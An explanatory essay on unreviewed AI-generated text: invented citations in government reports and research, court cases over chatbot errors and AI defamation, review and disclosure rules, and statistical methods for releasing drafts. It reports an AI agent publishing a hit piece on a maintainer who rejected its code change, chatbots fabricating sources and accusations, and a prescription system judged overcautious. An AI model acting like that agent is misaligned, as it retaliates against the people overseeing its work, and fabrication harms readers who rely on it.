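In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report examined a computer system that penalises unemployed people who do not meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model. Both Deloitte and the department that published the report could have looked up the references before publication.

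A month later, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described similar allegations about the firm's work for a Canadian province. In June 2026 another consulting firm, KPMG, withdrew a report on AI agents. Organisations including the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service said the report's claims about their use of AI were untrue, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders did the checking in both the KPMG case and the Australian case.

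The White House published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health in May 2025. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the studies it cited did not appear to exist. One listed author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she had not written the paper attributed to her. Officials replaced the references and blamed formatting problems, which can break links or garble titles but can't explain citations to studies that nobody wrote.

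South Africa went further and withdrew its whole draft national AI policy. The draft had passed through the communications department and then the Cabinet, which approved it in March and April 2026. The government published it for comment on 10 April, according to African News Agency. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports that at least six of the draft's 67 academic citations were false. Charlotin's reference-checking software had flagged at least four, Techdirt reports, and South African journalists found that the draft cited journals that did not exist. The minister withdrew it in late April. A Rest of World article on Scroll.in calls this the first time a government had withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations.

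Looking up all 67 references at five minutes each would have taken less than six hours. An official who checked 20 at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one of the six invented ones. The minister told Parliament there had been "a massive oversight" and that nobody had disclosed the use of AI, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026). Without that disclosure, each later reader could assume that the drafters had taken the references from works they had read, and Cabinet members probably never expected to check footnotes.

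The department suspended two officials while it investigated. It also planned new internal controls on AI and an outside expert panel, and moved public consultation into 2027, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. Skipping six hours of checking therefore delayed the policy by many months. Meanwhile, the home affairs department had suspended two officials over AI-hallucinated references in another Cabinet-approved document, TechCentral reports.

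A document can also stay in force until somebody challenges it. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations. Crosscheck is a little-known site, so this account needs confirmation.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, require staff to verify every citation before publication. In November 2026 they still had to delay a report, on correcting errors in the scientific record, by five days because some references gave the wrong first names for authors.

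All the references were to real publications, and the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) doesn't attribute the errors to a model. Staff had checked the citations earlier in the year but did not repeat the check after adding references in response to peer review. Quotations in Rosenbaum's book on truth may similarly have changed after an editor had seen them.

### Counting invented references in research

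Researchers can count invented references much more easily than invented facts, because large indexes cover most scholarly work. But a real reference can also match nothing in an index, because its title is misspelled or because it cites an old book or a paper in a journal that the index doesn't cover.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) searched papers on computing education and found 464 suspicious references. The researchers checked them by hand and confirmed only 30 (6.5%) as invented. They were cautious, so some of the other 434 may be invented too. But a journal that rejected papers on such flags alone would accuse many honest authors.

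Zhao and colleagues studied 111 million references without judging them individually. The references came from 2.5 million papers in four collections: arXiv, bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. The researchers searched for each title in two large indexes and used a model to set aside references to non-academic sources. This left about 1.7 million references, or 1.54%, without a match. A Google Scholar search then reduced that number.

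To estimate how many of the rest are invented, they compare the unmatched share with its level before ChatGPT. If 10 references in 1,000 had no match in 2022 and 14 have none now, they would attribute the extra four to language models. This removes ordinary errors from the estimate if their rate has stayed the same.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% (about one in 52) on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend continued after their data ended in August. Fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, which supports the view that models caused most of the rise.

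*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares this with a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who looked for individual fabricated references in biomedical papers. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe did the same for papers from three language technology conferences.

| Study | What it found | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | An estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 | Steepest rise from mid-2024 |
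| Topaz and colleagues | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | From one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Nearly 300 affected papers in 2024 and 2025 | Half at the most recent conference |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | 30 in 14 papers | From 3 to 17 in a year at one conference |

The studies all show invented references increasing, but their counts differ. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of biomedical papers. The Lancet study verified only references that carried an identifying number, so it could miss inventions without one. Zhao's estimate includes cases that nobody confirmed individually. It also counts only titles that don't exist, so it leaves out cases like a confirmed invention in *Testing Our Foundations* that had a real title and venue but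 the wrong authors throughout.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to a tenth of the list, grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a model's suggestions, most of which are real, without looking up each one. Researchers whose papers had invented references also tended to have published much less before 2023, so they may have been less able to recognise a suspicious title.

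An invented citation can stay in a manuscript even when the author suspects it is false. One author told Retraction Watch (2026) that AI tools kept adding false sources as she refined her drafts. She deleted some and kept others to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find. She then submitted the wrong version.

### Weren't there wrong citations before?

Wrong citations are much older than language models. Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, cites 2003 research estimating that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. The others probably copy the reference from another paper's list, along with any mistakes in it.

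Zhao's figures suggest that ordinary mismatches are still more common than invented citations. Most of these mismatches are real works with a garbled title or no entry in the index, and a patient reader can often find them. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose sharply, and old habits can't explain the rise. *Testing Our Foundations* found confirmed inventions only in the most recent papers. Some inventions may still come from deliberate fraud, and the Lancet study names paper mills, which sell fake research, as another possible cause.

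Better models should eventually reduce the number of invented citations. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the citations in literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fake. For *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) gave the same requests to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated citations, though some other models still did. Any invented citations in papers published in early 2026 came from older models, so those papers can't show whether this improvement has reached the literature.

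Results also depend on the task. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found very large differences between them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it answered only about half the time.

### How an invented source spreads

Tay, a librarian in Singapore, traced a nonexistent paper that had collected 43 citations on Google Scholar. Its supposed authors are real and have written on similar subjects. Some of the papers that cite it carry dates of 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the first mistake may have been human. (The citing papers are of such poor quality that Tay doesn't fully trust their dates.)

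Google Scholar helps an invented reference spread. When it finds a reference that matches no document, it can create a record from that reference, with a title and a citation count but no link to a text. A hurried author may assume from the record that the paper exists and cite it, which raises the count. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay describes elsewhere, 41.5% said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them.

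A chatbot with web search can make the same mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it said the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as fake because it found a social media post that had exposed it.

In the test of 26 models, however, those that fabricated a reference rarely repeated one already in circulation. Copying and searching therefore seem to explain repeated references like Tay's better than memorization during training does.

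Repetition also makes invented references harder to count. Zhao and colleagues treat a reference as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite the same title. An invented paper with 43 citations would probably pass that test, so their method is likely to miss the invented references that are cited most often.

### Screening and penalties

Existing checks stop few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Journal review therefore caught about 15%, well below the one third of errors that physicians caught in drafted messages. Peer reviewers are often overloaded and usually judge the argument rather than check that each source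 exists.

arXiv has responded with a penalty. Since May 2026 it has threatened authors with a one-year suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked model output, such as an invented reference or a chatbot's leftover remarks. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence". After the year, some authors must first get work through peer review elsewhere, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

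arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, so each has a reason to check the others' references. It makes exceptions for people whose names somebody added without consent, and for collaborations with thousands of members, which it trusts to find the person at fault. Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv uses software to find suspect papers and takes complaints from readers.

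ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, announced in November 2025 that it would reject papers with invented references without sending them to reviewers. Rejection delays the author by a few months, since they can correct the references and submit the paper to another conference. A senior researcher may lose more, as when a professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned as associate dean in December 2025 after a scandal over AI-generated references.

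## Who answers for text that no person checked?

Researchers can check every reference in a paper before submitting it, but a company can't have someone read each reply from its website chatbot first, because customers expect an answer within seconds. These chatbots are designed to send replies unreviewed, so courts have had to decide who bears the loss when a reply is wrong.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

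Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while looking to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims made after travel.

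Moffatt bought full-price tickets each way and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty of care because Moffatt was its customer.

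Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

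The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other, so it was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He didn't say how much care would have been enough, and the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked.

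Rivers awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The decision, which a person wrote and signed, contains two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour, so by its own figures Moffatt should have received C$20 more.

The chatbot may not have been a language model, because Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers' reasoning applies either way, but a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. The award is also too small to make a company review every reply. If one reply in 10,000 led to such an award, the average cost would be about 8 cents a reply, far less than paying somebody to read each one. A company would do better to correct a wrong answer once it knew about it, and Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

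### Apple, New York City and Google

Apple's phones can condense several notifications into a one-line summary. In December 2024, BBC readers received a summary falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. It appeared under the BBC's name, although the BBC hadn't written it and no one at Apple had read it before it was sent. Another summary named the winner of the darts world championship before the final had begun. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that a summary could change a headline's meaning.

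New York City's chatbot for business owners went online in October 2023. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that it was giving advice that was illegal to follow, such as that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept it online and warned users that answers might be wrong. The city could therefore have penalized a business owner for following its own chatbot's advice. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut the chatbot down to save money.

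Google's AI Overviews, the model-written answers above its search results, are probably the most widely read unreviewed text. In the latest measurement, from February 2026, Oumi found 91% of the answers accurate, up from 85% in October. The questions came from SimpleQA, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. Oumi used software to capture each overview and the pages it linked to, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the answer was right. It then adjusted the result for GPT-5's mistakes on a hand-checked sample.

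Oumi also tested whether the linked pages supported the answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the pages did not fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. Google's newer model was right more often, but readers who opened the links were less likely to be able to confirm its answers. Google disputes the study, and people's ordinary searches may well be easier to answer than SimpleQA's questions.

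### An agent with its own blog

Air Canada and Google were easy to identify, but when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a named person in February 2026, nobody knew who was running it.

The agent had submitted a change to Matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the change because the project requires a human in the loop for new contributions. He had also set that task aside for beginners. The agent then wrote a 1,100-word post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and published it on its own blog. (The Ars Technica article with invented quotes from Shambaugh was about this post.)

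The operator came forward anonymously a few days later. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the operator describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find bugs, submit fixes and blog frequently, so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

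The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before publication. If that is true, the agent's only supervisor learned what it had written only after it was published, like any other reader of the blog. The companies whose models it used could not easily have supervised it either, because the operator switched between several providers and none of them saw everything the agent did.

The file that set the agent's personality contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down if the agent was right. The file's one firm rule was "Don't be an asshole". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that Shambaugh believes the operator's account, but the operator is anonymous and nobody has confirmed what they said. The operator also hasn't explained why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

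About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had gone straight to its blog. He thinks this is because the post was persuasive and checking every claim takes too much work. Anyone who wanted to hold the operator liable would first have to identify the operator.

### Walters v. OpenAI

A person can sue over a false statement that damages their reputation, but defamation law developed for statements that somebody chose to make. In 2023 a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The accusation was made up, and Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

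Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out three grounds for the ruling, each sufficient on its own.

The first ground was that the output did not defame Walters, because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken it as fact. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings to the journalist. He had also seen general notices that ChatGPT might give wrong information, and in the end he did not believe the accusation. This ground depends heavily on who the reader was. A warning would protect OpenAI less if a reader had reason to trust the answer, or if somebody copied the accusation into an article without the warning.

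The second ground was fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or knew that it was probably circulating false information. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that he had not even shown ordinary negligence, which is easier to prove. The third ground was that he had not shown any damage to himself.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the suit bogus but criticises the opinion. He reads it as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucination can never have acted with actual malice. That would be generous to developers, because no employee sees what a model writes for a single user, so the company can hardly know that a particular statement is false. A public figure would then have almost no chance of winning over the first occurrence of a fabrication,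 however damaging. But if every fabrication proved negligence, fault would no longer matter, and the court rejected that too.

Once somebody has complained about a false statement, the company that published it can no longer say it didn't know. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. The solar company blames Google for losses of $24.7 million in 2024. Google said it had "acted quickly to fix" the mistake, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* found that a search on 11 November 2025 still produced the claim. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a federal judge ruled in January that Google had waited too long to move the case to federal court. The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

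In a second American case against Google, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's former chatbot Bard accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and gave arguments for executing him. The Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Judge Meghan Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents and put off the new questions about AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

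One of those questions is whether Google deliberately biased the model against Starbuck. He bases this allegation on the chatbot's own answers, which are weak evidence because a model that produces false accusations can also produce a false explanation for them. Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Better evidence of deliberate bias would help Starbuck prove the fault that Walters could not.

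### Google's "own statements" in Munich

In the strictest ruling so far, a regional court in Munich ordered Google on 28 May 2026 to stop making certain false claims about two related publishing companies in its AI Overviews (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The overview for that search began with a yes, described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as company listings after supposed phone calls, and advised readers what to do. It had mixed the publishers up with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers.

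Under earlier German rulings, a search engine has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation, because it can't investigate every website it links to and people could hardly use the web without search engines. The Munich court held that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and people can find websites without the overview. The court also noted that the publishers could not have sued the linked websites instead, since those websites had never made the claims.

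Google argued that readers can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and the court added that it would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Oumi's results are another reason to doubt Google's argument, because the links did not fully support the text for more than half of the correct answers.

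The publishers did not have to prove fault, which is a major difference from Walters. German courts can order whoever causes such an infringement to stop, even if they were not careless, and Google could have to pay up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. But the publishers only wanted Google to stop, which is less than Walters asked for. He sued for defamation and failed partly because he could not show any damage.

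The ruling doesn't require a person to read every overview. The court mentioned "control mechanisms" that would compare the text with its sources, and software could do that. It also considered whether Google's duty to check might begin only after a complaint, but didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained on 2 February by letter, by email and through Google's online form. Three weeks later, Google asked them for more information but had still not compared the overview with its sources.

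Taking down one faulty answer won't be enough. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court still saw a risk of repetition, since the model could generate similar text at any time. Unlike a newspaper, which can delete a false sentence, Google has to prevent its system from making the same claim again in other words.

SKW Schwarz also describes a Berlin ruling four days later in Google's favor. The owner of several perfume brands objected to AI Overviews that pointed searchers to cheaper "scent twins". The court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. The overview largely repeated the search results, with a supporting link for each statement. Trademark law and the law on false statements apply different tests, so the rulings don't contradict each other. But together they suggest that a company takes a greater risk when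 its model adds claims or advice that the sources don't contain.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal. A higher court may disagree with the ruling. If the ruling stands, Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company would have to withdraw its whole product. Techdirt also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many uses of AI agents unprofitable. That would be a real loss if it kept useful services off the market. But a service that can't pay for the harm it does profits at the expense of the people it harms, which is the problem Catalini and colleagues wanted liability to solve.

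### Rules that depend on review

Courts usually decide who pays for an error after it has done harm. Some rules instead depend on whether a person looked at the text before publication.

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires publishers to disclose when AI generated a text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A publisher is exempt if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaking it can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

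The Act doesn't define how closely a reviewer has to read. The word "or" might allow a publisher to rely on editorial procedures without anyone reading the text. A voluntary code of practice is meant to help publishers comply. Under its first draft, from December 2025, publishers using the exemption would record the person responsible, the date of approval and the version approved.

American brokers have a stricter rule. Under Rule 2210 of FINRA, which oversees them, a qualified supervisor at the firm, called a registered principal, must approve each "retail communication" before the firm uses it. A retail communication is generally written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm must supervise but generally does not have to approve in advance. Under FINRA's guidance, firms are as responsible for what their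 chatbots write as for what their employees write.

Approving text in advance is practical when many people receive the same text, such as a brochure. When a chatbot gives each customer a different answer, someone would have to read every answer, as with the Post's personalised podcasts. Many of these answers probably count as correspondence, so the rule requires advance approval mainly where it takes little work per reader.

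In August 2025, the volunteers who run English Wikipedia began letting administrators delete an article immediately if its text shows clear signs that a model wrote it and nobody reviewed it, such as remarks to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. Otherwise, volunteers may discuss a deletion for a week while the article stays online. One volunteer who reviews new articles had complained of a constant flood of terrible drafts.

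In March 2026 Wikipedia went further and banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copyedit an editor's own writing or translate from another language's Wikipedia. Even an article that a model wrote and a person carefully checked would break the rule. The ban excludes some good work, but it spares volunteers from working out how carefully a stranger checked the text.

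### Does a signature mean that somebody read the text?

An inspector can easily see when an approval is missing. In March 2024 FINRA fined the broker M1 Finance $850,000 over misleading posts by influencers it paid, which no principal had approved. It is much harder to tell whether a principal who approved a text had read it, because their name appears in the file whether they studied a brochure for ten minutes or approved it without opening it.

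People often approve work without paying much attention. Before Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, about five in six of its pull requests got little more than a glance, and Boonstra saw developers approve agents' requests by reflex. Lawyers already vouch for the filings they sign, yet courts keep sanctioning them for invented citations. Even a sincere reading may not help much, since the physicians in Biro's study missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

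A required signature can still help, because it makes one person responsible for the check. The Chicago Sun-Times printed its list of fake books after each company in the chain assumed that its supplier had checked it. If a named editor at the newspaper had been required to approve the supplement, that editor would have known that they were responsible for checking it and would have to answer for the result. They might still have signed without looking, but they would have had more reason to look up a title or two than anyone actually had.

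Records can also expose the most careless reviews. At 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word report takes five minutes to read, so a person who approved 60 of them in an hour did not read them properly. This check works only if the record includes the time of each approval as well as the date, and a reviewer who knows about it can evade it by leaving each report open without reading it.

The EU exemption gives publishers a reason to claim reviews they did not do. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 AI-written articles a month on public affairs. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 167 hours. Labelling them takes almost no effort, but readers may trust them less. Falsely claiming to have reviewed them also takes almost no effort and avoids the label, so it is the most attractive choice for a dishonest publisher unless an authority is likely to ask for proof. Accepting editorial responsibility adds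 some risk, because it makes it harder for the publisher to blame the software in court.

Some publishers will probably label their text rather than review it. The rule won't have made them read any more of it, but the label will tell readers that the text may be unreviewed. It would be worse for readers if somebody approved an article without reading it and it therefore carried no label, because they would have less reason to check it themselves.

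Wikipedia's approach requires no one to sign for the text, but it catches only careless people. Since September 2026, its editing software has warned users who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot. An editor can remove those traces, and a fabrication that cites a real source will pass until a volunteer opens the source.

To find out whether approvers actually read the text, a regulator could have firms test them with planted errors, as a hospital could test its clinicians. None of these rules requires such a test. Without one, a firm can prove that somebody approved a text, but not that the approval made the text more accurate.

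## What can be released without a person reading it?

If people often approve text without reading it, an organisation may do better to drop the approval step and use a check whose failures it can measure. The oldest method is to have people approve a set of templates once. A program then takes figures from a data feed, picks a template and fills in the names and numbers. The Associated Press has published stories about companies' quarterly earnings this way since 2014, which let it cover more than ten times as many companies.

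People write the sentences for such a program in advance, so unlike a language model, it can't invent a quote or a source. Checking also takes little time per story. If editors spend 20 hours testing a template that then produces 3,000 stories, that comes to 24 seconds a story. But the program will still publish a false story when the data are false.

On 21 June 2017, the Los Angeles Times sent out a story reporting a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. The story was written by Quakebot, the newspaper's program for turning automatic alerts from the US Geological Survey (USGS) into short articles. Researchers at Caltech had corrected the earthquake's location in an old record, which set off a USGS alert, according to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017). The newspaper retracted the story 20 minutes later, Honolulu Star-Advertiser's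 *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* reports.

Two simple automated checks would have stopped the story. A program can reject any earthquake with a future date, and this alert was dated 29 June 2025, eight years in the future. *California earthquake alarm sounded* gives the date as the reason few other news organisations reacted. A program could also have looked for the earthquake on the USGS website, where it never appeared. The alerts carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them, so Quakebot was republishing another program's unreviewed output.

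A company can let a language model choose only among replies that people have already approved. The model may choose the wrong reply, but it can't make one up. The drawback is that a customer with an unusual question gets a standard answer.

### Sending only the doubtful drafts to people

When the model has to write its own text, a company can still save reading time by selective release, which means releasing the drafts that seem safe and sending the rest to a person. Suppose a particular draft has a chance q of being wrong. In the cost model, releasing it unread costs qL on average, and reviewing it costs r + (1 − d)qL. Review is cheaper when r is less than dqL, so the draft should go to a person when

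q > r/(dL)

Suppose a letter costs $3 to review and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong drafts. If an error costs $40, review saves money only when more than 9.4% of drafts are wrong. If an error costs $200, that threshold falls to 1.9%.

Fanconi and van der Schaar trace the idea to Chow's work on machines that read printed characters (*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2025). Chow's general rule, published in 1970, is that a machine should decline to name a character when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If the reviewer catches every error, d is 1 and the rule for drafts is the same as Chow's.

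A company might have 1,000 letters, 50 of them wrong, and use a score to choose 300 for people to review, including 40 of the wrong ones. At three minutes a letter, the review takes 15 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000. If the reviewers correct 32 errors and miss 8, 18 errors go out, including the 10 in letters nobody read. Reviewing every letter and catching errors at the same rate would leave 10. If the company picked 300 letters at random, they would include only about 15 of the wrong ones, and about 38 errors would go out.

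If reading costs a dollar a minute, using the score saves $2,100 in reading but lets through 8 more errors than full review, so it is cheaper than full review unless an error costs more than about $260. It is the cheapest option overall when an error costs between $28 and about $172. Below that range, releasing everything unread is cheaper, and above it, writing everything by hand is. Without the score, full review of the same letters was the cheapest option only when an error cost between $75 and $100.

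(Reading these letters costs nearly as much as writing them, so the company could do better still by having staff write the 300 doubtful ones from scratch. If handwritten letters are never wrong, that is cheaper than reviewing the 300 drafts once an error costs more than $37.50.)

All this depends on the score. A score is *calibrated* if about 5% of the drafts it rates as 5% likely to be wrong really are wrong. An uncalibrated score can still put drafts in the right order. A company that has time to review 300 of its 1,000 drafts a day can send reviewers the 300 rated most likely to be wrong, but it won't know whether the other 700 are safe to release.

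Fanconi and van der Schaar built a system in which a small model answers first, a larger model takes over when the small one's confidence is low, and a person decides when the system is still too uncertain. They measured confidence in several ways, such as asking the model for a number, or asking it whether the answer is correct and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". Such raw scores tend to cluster near certainty, so they corrected them using 100 questions with known answers. On general and medical exam questions, the system was in most cases more accurate than a single model and cost less to run.

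The questions each had one right answer, and the main tests used small Llama models, which make plenty of mistakes to learn from. A company would learn much less from a hundred examples of a good model's output. If 1.9% of the drafts scored as safe were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain no wrong ones about 15% of the time.

The system keeps adjusting its thresholds once it is in use, based on people's answers to the questions it sends them. Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that those answers are correct. A reviewer who misses errors would lead the system to treat some wrong drafts as correct. The system also gets no feedback on the answers it releases without review, so its confident errors there go uncorrected.

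One remedy is to check a sample of the released drafts. In the letters example, 10 of each day's 700 unread letters are wrong. Someone who checks 50 of them a day, which takes two and a half hours, has a 47% chance of finding no error on a given day but only about a 2% chance of finding none in five days. Unless the company holds the letters until the check is finished, it will find errors only after the letters have gone out, but the check still shows whether the score works after a change of model or a new kind of customer request.

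### A field test with prescription renewals

Utah has provided some evidence on how well an AI system can separate routine cases from doubtful ones. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The system either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a clinician. During the first phase a doctor had to authorise every renewal, so the system's decisions could be compared with the doctors'.

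According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors considered the system overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on for clinical reasons.

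For every 1,000 requests, that means 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would have held up about 65 of them, and neither doctor would have approved about 22. Requiring approval from only one of the two doctors is a lenient standard, because the second doctor saw only the disputed cases and so could only raise the approval rate. But a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal was dangerous. According to a status report after about three months in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company rated the disagreements as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

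The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. One of the company's founders said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare doctors some unnecessary cases, but a lower threshold for approval usually also lets through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm those renewals do, which the agreement rates don't measure.

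### Removing uncertain claims

Selective release treats a draft as a single item, but a long draft may contain 30 sound claims and a doubtful one. Software can instead score each claim and delete those below a cut-off. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the cut-off so that the company can promise how often a released text will contain no false claims.

People check every claim in 99 earlier drafts. For each draft, the software finds the lowest score cut-off that would have removed all the false claims. It then sorts the 99 cut-offs in ascending order and uses the 90th for new drafts. If a new draft is of the same kind as the old ones, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. The chosen cut-off therefore has at least a 90% chance of removing all its false claims, even if the scores are poorly calibrated.

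Bad confidence scores make the text worse. If fabricated claims score as high as true ones, the software has to set the cut-off very high and will delete most of the true claims too. The guarantee would hold even if the software deleted everything. The method can't detect that a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy, and it may cause such an omission by deleting a correct line that has a low score.

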